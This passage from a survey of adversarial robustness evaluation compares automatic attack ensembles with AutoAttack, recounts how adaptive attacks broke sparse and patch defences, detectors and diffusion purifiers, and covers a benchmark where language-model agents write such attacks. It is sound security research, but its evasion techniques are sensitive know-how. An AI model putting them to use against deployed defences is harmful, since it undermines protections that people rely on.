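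This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best immediate option and never reverses a choice. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run if the result is unclear.

They chose the ensembles using 17 defended models (12 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet) and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. The two groups' average indices differed by less than 0.4 points in every norm, so the selection didn't noticeably overfit.

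Nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or software library as one of the training models, so they are not fully independent of the training models. But on the other four, the 12,000-query ensembles scored at least as high as AutoAttack in L1, L2 and L-infinity, so the related models don't seem to explain the results.

### Different norms need different attacks

The table shows how the algorithm divided 12,000 queries in each norm. A dash means that the attack wasn't available.

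| Norm | σ-zero | APGDmin | PDPGD or PDGD | ALMA | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 8,500 | – | 3,200 | – | 300 |
| L1 | – | 9,000 | 2,700 | 0 | 300 |
| L2 | – | 2,900 | 6,100 | 3,000 | 0 |
| L-infinity | – | 7,500 | 3,500 | – | 1,000 |

σ-zero received 71% of the L0 queries, and APGDmin received 75% of the L1 queries. The L2 ensemble is more mixed, with about half of the queries going to PDGD and a quarter each to ALMA and APGDmin. Under L-infinity, APGDmin again received the most, but PDPGD only joined at the 12,000-query level. The smaller L-infinity ensembles use APGDmin and FMN alone.

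An attack that is strong on its own isn't always useful in an ensemble. DDN tied for the best L2 index on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench and came first on ImageNet, yet the algorithm gave it no L2 queries, probably because its good solutions overlap too much with those of the other attacks. The algorithm included FMN in the L0 and L1 ensembles with only 300 queries, because a short run was enough to find most of what FMN could add.

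The ensembles also make little use of targeted attacks in the two norms where APGDmin dominates. AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes in turn, but the algorithm allocated no queries to targeted runs under L1 and only 100 under L-infinity, favoring new random starting points instead. Targeted runs were more useful under L0 and L2, where they took more than 40% and 35% of the queries, respectively.

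One procedure can build an ensemble for each of the four norms, but not a single ensemble that works for all of them. The quality of each ensemble also depends on having good attacks to choose from. Without σ-zero, the L0 ensemble would have to rely on PDPGD and FMN, which scored well below it in AttackBench.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

The next table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. AutoAttack's average index is calculated from the figures for each model. The last two rows use the standard budgets. A positive advantage means that the ensemble reduced the models' accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

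| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average index, AutoAttack | 97.8 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| Average index, 4,000 queries | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Average index, 12,000 queries | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Models where 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack's index | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models where 12,000 queries left accuracy as low or lower | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average advantage in accuracy, 12,000 queries (points) | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

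At the standard budgets, the 12,000-query ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack in 28 of 39 cases. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000. The comparison somewhat favours AutoAttack, because the algorithm optimised the whole curve rather than accuracy at these budgets.

Most of the L2 advantage comes from ImageNet. On average, the ensemble left accuracy 2.9 points lower than AutoAttack did on the five held-out ImageNet models, compared with 0.7 points on the eight CIFAR-10 models. The largest gap was on a model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues that was built to resist L-infinity attacks, not L2 attacks. AutoAttack left it with 20.3% accuracy and the ensemble with 15.5%.

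The ensembles don't always save computation. AutoAttack stops on an image once it finds an adversarial example, while the ensembles used their full allowance on every image. Under L1, AutoAttack used about 1,600 queries per image on average. The 4,000-query ensemble used more than twice as many but matched AutoAttack's accuracy on only two of the 13 models. The 12,000-query ensemble matched it on ten, but used more than seven times as many queries as AutoAttack. Under L2, the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, and AutoAttack used more queries than the ensemble on seven of them, up to about 7,000.

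An evaluator who only cares about one budget could stop attacking each image once the ensemble found a small enough change, which would reduce computation. The ensembles have a clearer advantage for an evaluator who wants the whole curve, because AutoAttack has to run again for every budget.

Scionis and colleagues had to do this to calculate AutoAttack's index. They ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve lies below such a line, this makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The error could be largest where only a few robust images remain, because accuracy there often falls slowly over a wide range of budgets. Under L-infinity, five of the ensemble's ten wins on the index were by less than 0.3 points, so a small error could reverse some of them. The comparison at the standard budgets doesn't have this problem and is the better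 evidence. It supports the L2 result strongly and the L1 result moderately, and it gives no reason to replace AutoAttack under L-infinity.

### What a high index can miss

The optimality index measures how close an ensemble comes to the best curve from its own pool of attacks. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples, the index can be near 100% while the measured robustness is far too high. An index of 99% therefore doesn't mean the measured curve is within 1% of the true one. This matters less when comparing two attacks on one model, because both scores use the same best curve and the attack with the smaller area under its curve scores higher.

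The most obvious gap is the lack of gradient-free attacks. On the Xiao model, which masks its gradients, L1 accuracy was more than 50 points lower under Square Attack than under three gradient attacks. A pool of gradient attacks could give similar results on such a model and still greatly overestimate its robustness. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't evaluate such defences faithfully. AutoAttack is safer here because it includes Square Attack.

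The gap is probably more serious under L0, where random search often beats gradient attacks even without gradient masking. Sparse-RS would be a natural addition to the pool, but it works with a fixed number of pixels, so it would need a search over budgets to return a distance.

Scionis and colleagues also didn't compare their L0 ensemble with Sparse-AutoAttack. A direct comparison would need adjustment, because Sparse-AutoAttack counts pixels and their ensemble counts single colour values. Matyasko and Chau have shown how to make PDPGD count pixels, by keeping or deleting a pixel's three colour values together. Without that comparison, a high L0 index only shows that the ensemble does nearly as well as the rest of its pool.

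The L0 ensemble scored lowest on C15 and C16, the two benchmark models that Zhong and colleagues trained against L0 attacks, which is a specific reason for caution. At 4,000 queries it scored 91.1% on C15 and 92.5% on C16, compared with at least 95.8% on every other model. At 12,000 queries its scores on these two models rose to 98.2% and 98.1%, still the two lowest. C15 was one of the 17 models used to choose the ensemble, so the low score on it isn't a failure to generalise.

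Even the best L0 curve for these two models may be too high. Scionis and colleagues ran σ-zero with its default settings, which had worked far worse than adjusted ones on two L0-trained models by the same researchers. The pool includes FMN, which was also much stronger than the default σ-zero on those models. But adding the adjusted σ-zero could still lower the best curve considerably, which would lower the same ensemble's index.

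This also limits a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues recommend for comparing defences. They test a new defence with 4,000 queries and reject it if its curve is below the 12,000-query curve of an established one. More queries wouldn't reverse the rejection, because they can only lower the new defence's curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, so a stronger attack might lower it. The shortcut saves time when the defences are similar and the attacks work well on both, but it would be risky if the established defence were C16.

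### Other automatic builders

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, introduced AutoAE, which builds an ensemble greedily by repeatedly adding the attack with the largest gain in success rate per extra iteration. They proved that it reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible success rate for the same number of iterations. The proof relies on diminishing returns. Each broken image counts only once, so an attack never adds more to a large ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it.

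The guarantee is weak in practice and covers only the model and images used to build the ensemble. If the best possible ensemble broke 50% of the images, the constructed one would be guaranteed to break only 32%. The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for L-infinity and one for L2, each using a single CIFAR-10 model, and tested them on 45 defences. The new ensembles were at least as strong as the existing ones on all but one defence, and on 29 they lowered accuracy below any previously reported figure. The improvements were often tiny. On the top-ranked L-infinity model, for example, AutoAttack left 66.58% accuracy and AutoAE left 66.53%.

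Other automatic methods solve different problems. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses an evolutionary algorithm to chain attacks, each starting from the previous one's result. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) searches for an attack suited to a particular defence. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) generates new label-only attacks for L2, and notes that L-infinity would need a separate search space. *HO-FMN* (2024) tunes FMN's settings, which could help with problems like σ-zero's poor defaults, but it improves one attack rather than combining several.

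Of these methods, only the one by Scionis and colleagues has produced ensembles for L0 and L1, and none has a published ensemble for patches or unions of norms. The greedy algorithm only needs a distance for each image, so extending it should be possible. For patches, the distance could be the width of the smallest patch that fools the model.

Unions would be even easier, because the existing ensembles already give the distances. Suppose the smallest changes that fool a model on one image are 18 in L1, 0.6 in L2 and 10/255 in L-infinity. Dividing these by the usual budgets of 12, 0.5 and 8/255 gives 1.5, 1.2 and 1.25. The smallest ratio is 1.2, so the model classifies the image correctly until all three budgets grow by that factor. Repeating this for every image would give a curve of union accuracy without any further attacks.

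## What have hand-built attacks found that ready-made suites missed?

A person builds an adaptive attack by hand by studying how one defence works and looking for its weak point. These attacks have broken several seemingly strong defences against sparse changes and patches. In the best-documented cases, the defence cleans up the image before passing it to a classifier, and the original tests attacked only the classifier. Today's suites would probably have exposed the weaknesses of these defences if run on the whole system. Fixed suites work less well against detectors, very slow defences and purifiers that use diffusion models.

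### The sparse Fourier defence

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, proposed a defence against L0 attacks that tries to undo the attacker's changes. A small picture such as an MNIST digit is close to a sum of a few wave patterns, which is also why JPEG compression works. A few repainted pixels, in contrast, spread over nearly all the patterns. The defence uses this difference to separate the picture from the attack. Given an attacked image, it repeats two steps:

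1. Subtract the current estimate of the attacker's changes from the image, and keep only the k strongest wave patterns. The result is the new estimate of the original picture.
2. Subtract the estimated picture from the attacked image, and keep only the t pixels with the largest differences. These are the new estimate of the changes.

The classifier then labels the estimated picture. Bafna and colleagues trained it on pictures compressed in the same way, with k = 40 for MNIST. They proved that the estimate is close to the compressed original if t is at most a constant times n/k, where n is the number of pixels. For MNIST, n/k is 784/40, or about 20. The proof doesn't guarantee that the classifier labels the estimate correctly.

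In their tests, they attacked the undefended classifier and then ran the defence on the finished adversarial images. An L0 attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to zero, and the defence restored it to 72.8% on MNIST and 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The defence had an advantage here because it was given the number of pixels the attack had changed in each image. Against JSMA, an older L0 attack, it kept accuracy on MNIST at 93.5% with 15 changed pixels and 77.7% with 55.

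The last figure should have raised suspicion, because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people classify an MNIST digit differently, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

Bafna and colleagues considered an attacker who targets the defence itself, but thought it unclear how this could work because they believed the defence was not differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues found that it was. Choosing the strongest patterns is a discrete step, but the chosen patterns keep their exact strengths, so a gradient can pass through them. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the defence and classifier together, it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

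The attack changes a median of 14.8 pixels, which implies that it fools the defended model on about half the images with a budget of 15 pixels. Robust accuracy wasn't reported, but the defence seems to add almost no robustness. The original evaluation used the wrong threat model, because its attacker didn't know about the defence.

Sparse-AutoAttack would probably have caught this because it includes Sparse-RS, which needs only the final scores. That is also why Sparse-RS worked against the ABS defences. But an evaluator who ran the suite on the classifier alone and then cleaned the resulting images would repeat the original mistake.

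### Smoothing patches and masking them out

Two early patch defences failed in a similar way. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) starts from the observation that colours change sharply from pixel to pixel inside most adversarial patches. The defence darkens such regions:

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ g(x))

Here g(x) measures how sharply the image changes around each pixel, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Digital watermarking, a defence by Hayes, instead looks for a dense region of pixels that strongly influence the classifier's output and masks it. In an unaltered image, that region is often the object itself, so the defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

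Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, first roughly reproduced the published results with an iterative gradient attack on the classifier alone, then included the defence in the attack. They computed gradients directly through the smoothing step. Watermarking has no usable gradient, so they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues. The attack runs the real defence to get the model's prediction, but computes the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged.

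The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet in percent, for patches of three sizes. The smallest covers about 2% of the image.

| Defence | Attack includes the defence | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | No | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient smoothing | Yes | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital watermarking | No | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital watermarking | Yes | 13 | 8 | 5 |

The attacker could place these patches only in the corners, so an attack that also chose the position might reduce accuracy further. Gradient smoothing's designers had described it as resistant to BPDA. Their result was misleading because BPDA only approximates the gradient, and an attack can do better by using the real gradient where one exists.

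Both original evaluations again assumed an attacker who ignores the defence. Watermarking also obstructs gradients, so its evaluation needed BPDA or a gradient-free attack as well as a corrected threat model. LOAP would probably have broken gradient smoothing if the evaluator had included the smoothing step. Among ready-made attacks, Patch-RS is the better candidate against watermarking because it needs no gradients.

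### Models with nothing to bypass

Adversarially trained models have no separate cleaning step for a hand-built attack to target. L1-AutoAttack was enough to correct the published L1 figures for the models trained on several norms, with no need to study how each model worked.

The clearest case of today's sparse suite missing adversarial examples that a hand-tuned attack finds involves one of Zhong and colleagues' L0-trained models. After Cinà and colleagues changed two of σ-zero's settings, it became far stronger on that model than any attack in Sparse-AutoAttack, although Sparse-RS had fewer queries than usual in the comparison. The ready-made attacks used the right threat model but searched it badly.

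### Newer patch detectors and removers

Many recent patch defences use a second neural network to find the patch and remove it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared such defences first under fixed attacks and then under attacks designed to evade each one. NutNet and PAD did best under the fixed attacks, raising average precision on people from 30.7% without a defence to 76.5% and 76.1% respectively.

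The adaptive attacks lowered PAD's score only slightly but easily bypassed SAC, which trains a network to outline patches. An attacker could evade gradient smoothing by adding a loss term that rewards smoother patches. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, a diffusion-based defence, even though DIFFender scored much lower under fixed attacks (56.2%).

PAD's resistance may be gradient masking rather than real robustness. The benchmark attributes this resistance to PAD's large general-purpose segmentation model, which makes the gradients hard to optimise. A gradient-free attack would be a good check, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. The usual random search is hardly practical, because 10,000 queries would take about three and a half days for a single image.

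The benchmark gives a better explanation of why Jedi and Zmask resist attacks. Jedi looks for areas with unusually unpredictable detail, and Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network. Effective patches tend to have these properties, so hiding them makes a patch weaker.

*SpaNN* (2025) supports part of this argument. It introduces another patch detector and tests it with a patch optimised to avoid detection, which was less effective at fooling the object detector. The same patch also evaded the detection versions of Jedi and another defence, Themis, far more often than their own papers reported for adaptive attackers, even though it was not designed against either. Jedi is therefore easier to evade than its original evaluation suggested, but evading it seems to make the patch less effective.

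*IAP* (2025) gets past these defences another way, by searching for a position and colours that make the patch nearly invisible. In about 70% of its examples, the area that most influenced the classifier didn't overlap the patch, which would defeat a defence that looks for the patch there. The attack had high success rates against all six patch defences tested, including digital watermarking, Jedi, SAC and DIFFender. An older patch succeeded against the same six in 0% to 46.8% of cases.

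*IAP* created its examples using only the classifier and did not need to target each defence separately. A faint patch is also a valid attack under any ordinary patch budget, so earlier tests used a threat model that included such patches but searched too little of it. Nothing in the standard patch attacks favours faint patches when they run on the classifier alone. Structured Sparse-PGD can limit how much each pixel changes, so adding a few runs with such a limit would improve a patch suite with little extra computation.

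### Purification with diffusion models

Purification tries to remove a perturbation without first locating it. Simple versions compress the image or add random noise, and they still fail when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers for AI agents that read web pages as images. On 60 pages, JPEG compression gave 40.0% robust accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3% against one who did. For random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. These attacks did not use patches or sparse changes, but they expose the same mistake that Chiang and colleagues found six years earlier.

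DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, which generates natural pictures by removing noise. BPDA is a poor test of DiffPure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that JPEG and simple filters barely change a clean image, so an attack can reasonably compute gradients as if they did nothing. A diffusion purifier changes even clean images substantially, so this approximation gives the attack a misleading gradient.

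The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes how attackers can break DiffPure by computing the gradient through every denoising step. They process the steps in segments to limit memory use. A purifier that survives BPDA may therefore have only obstructed the attack without making the model robust.

The object-detector benchmark attributes DIFFender's resistance to the diffusion model's randomness, which makes adaptive attacks harder to optimise. The standard remedy is to average gradients over many random runs. Unless DIFFender resists a patch attack that does this and uses the full gradient, its relative robustness is weak evidence for the defence. Patch-RS doesn't use gradients, but randomness makes it harder to tell whether a change improved the patch, so it would need to repeat many of its queries.

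### Detectors need a different test

A detector flags attacked images rather than classifying them correctly, so an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the image. Sparse-AutoAttack and the patch attacks optimise only for misclassification, so high detection rates against them don't show that a detector is robust.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, introduced a detector that checks a batch of images against a set of known clean ones. It compares how widely the classifier's internal features vary within each group, and how the features of individual images respond to random noise. It combines both measurements and sets the threshold so that at most 5% of clean batches trigger an alarm.

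On CIFAR-10, USAD flagged nearly every batch of 50 Sparse-PGD examples, at budgets from 10 to 100 pixels. It did almost as well against L1-APGD. Both attacks were the ordinary versions, which try to fool only the classifier, so these tests don't show whether a sparse attack could also evade USAD.

USAD's L-infinity experiments suggest how much this could matter. Zhou and colleagues modified PGD to raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's measurement at the same time, with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the percentage of adversarial batches that the detector flagged with each measurement alone and with both together.

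| Measurement | 10 images, ordinary PGD | 10 images, evading PGD | 50 images, ordinary PGD | 50 images, evading PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100.0 | 18.6 | 100.0 | 61.4 |
| Response to noise | 48.6 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| Both (USAD) | 100.0 | 81.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The spread of features appeared to be a perfect detector only when attacks were not designed to evade it. The full detector was much more robust to evasion, but the iterative attacks in this study ran for only five iterations, and a longer or better-designed attack could be more effective.

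Adversarial images can also go undetected when they share a batch with ordinary users' images. USAD flagged only 35.0% of batches containing 40 clean images and 10 PGD examples, even though the PGD examples were not designed to evade it.

Earlier work suggests a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 defence that combined a classifier with a detector. They picked an ordinary image from another class and changed the attacked image until the network's internal features matched those of the ordinary image:

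L(x′) = ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖²

Here Φ gives the internal features, x′ is the attacked image and x_t is the ordinary image from the other class. If the features match, anything the defence calculates from them matches too. The attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on every image.

USAD also relies on internal features, so feature matching is an obvious attack to try. Sparse-PGD could minimise the feature-matching loss directly, and Sparse-RS could accept only swaps that reduce it. USAD's noise test would make the attack harder, because the features would also have to respond to noise as those of clean images do. A budget of 20 pixels may be too small to achieve all this, but only an experiment can show whether it is.

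### The case for fixed suites

Hand-built attacks also have serious weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading conferences, even though nearly all the original papers had already included some form of adaptive attack. Many used an attack that had broken an earlier defence but hadn't been properly adapted to the new one. Asking researchers to design an attack against their own defence therefore doesn't guarantee a good test, and they have little incentive to find an attack that works.

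A fixed suite avoids some of these mistakes because it leaves fewer choices to the evaluator, and it makes results easier to compare. The object-detector benchmark criticises earlier patch studies for using different settings, attacks and patch positions. Results from hand-built attacks are also hard to compare, because a defence that an expert studied for a month may score lower than a worse defence that nobody examined closely.

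However, even with a fixed suite, the evaluator has to decide what counts as the model under attack, include every cleaning step, supply a gradient where a step has none, average over any randomness, and define success when there is a detector. Many of the original tests went wrong at these points. Researchers can also overfit to a fixed suite. For example, training on Sparse-PGD probably inflates a model's score under Sparse-AutoAttack.

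Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They recommend starting with simple attacks and adding complexity only when those fail. A good suite therefore works as a first step. A low score on it is enough to reject a defence, and its scores give useful rankings of models that differ only in how they were trained. A high score for a new kind of defence is much weaker evidence, so a hand-built attack should follow.

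### Can language-model agents write the attacks?

If software could study a defence and design an attack for it, adaptive testing might become almost as routine as running a suite. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified defences written as teaching exercises. A language-model agent gets each defence's code and succeeds if its adversarial images reduce accuracy to less than half the original level.

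The agent works in four stages. It gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tries a one-step gradient attack, and extends that attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, a success rate of 21%. Most failures therefore happened before the agent tried an attack. None of the models in the study broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. The cheapest model cost about $0.51 per defence and the most expensive about $3.74.

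A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and an ensemble of agents broke 37%, along with 87% of the teaching exercises. These models are no longer current, so the results probably understate what agents can do now. The results already weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed procedure works against every defence, but an agent can read the code and choose a different approach for each one.

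The benchmark doesn't show whether agents can break sparse or patch defences. Every attack in it uses an L-infinity budget, and none of the 46 papers behind the published defences has a title about sparse changes or patches.

Extending it to these threats should be fairly easy. The evaluator only needs to count the changed pixels or check the patch's size, then run the complete defence on the result. The attacks could be simpler to write, since Sparse-RS and Patch-RS need a working defence but no gradients. An agent that completed only the first stage could run them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed that stage on nearly three times as many defences as it broke.
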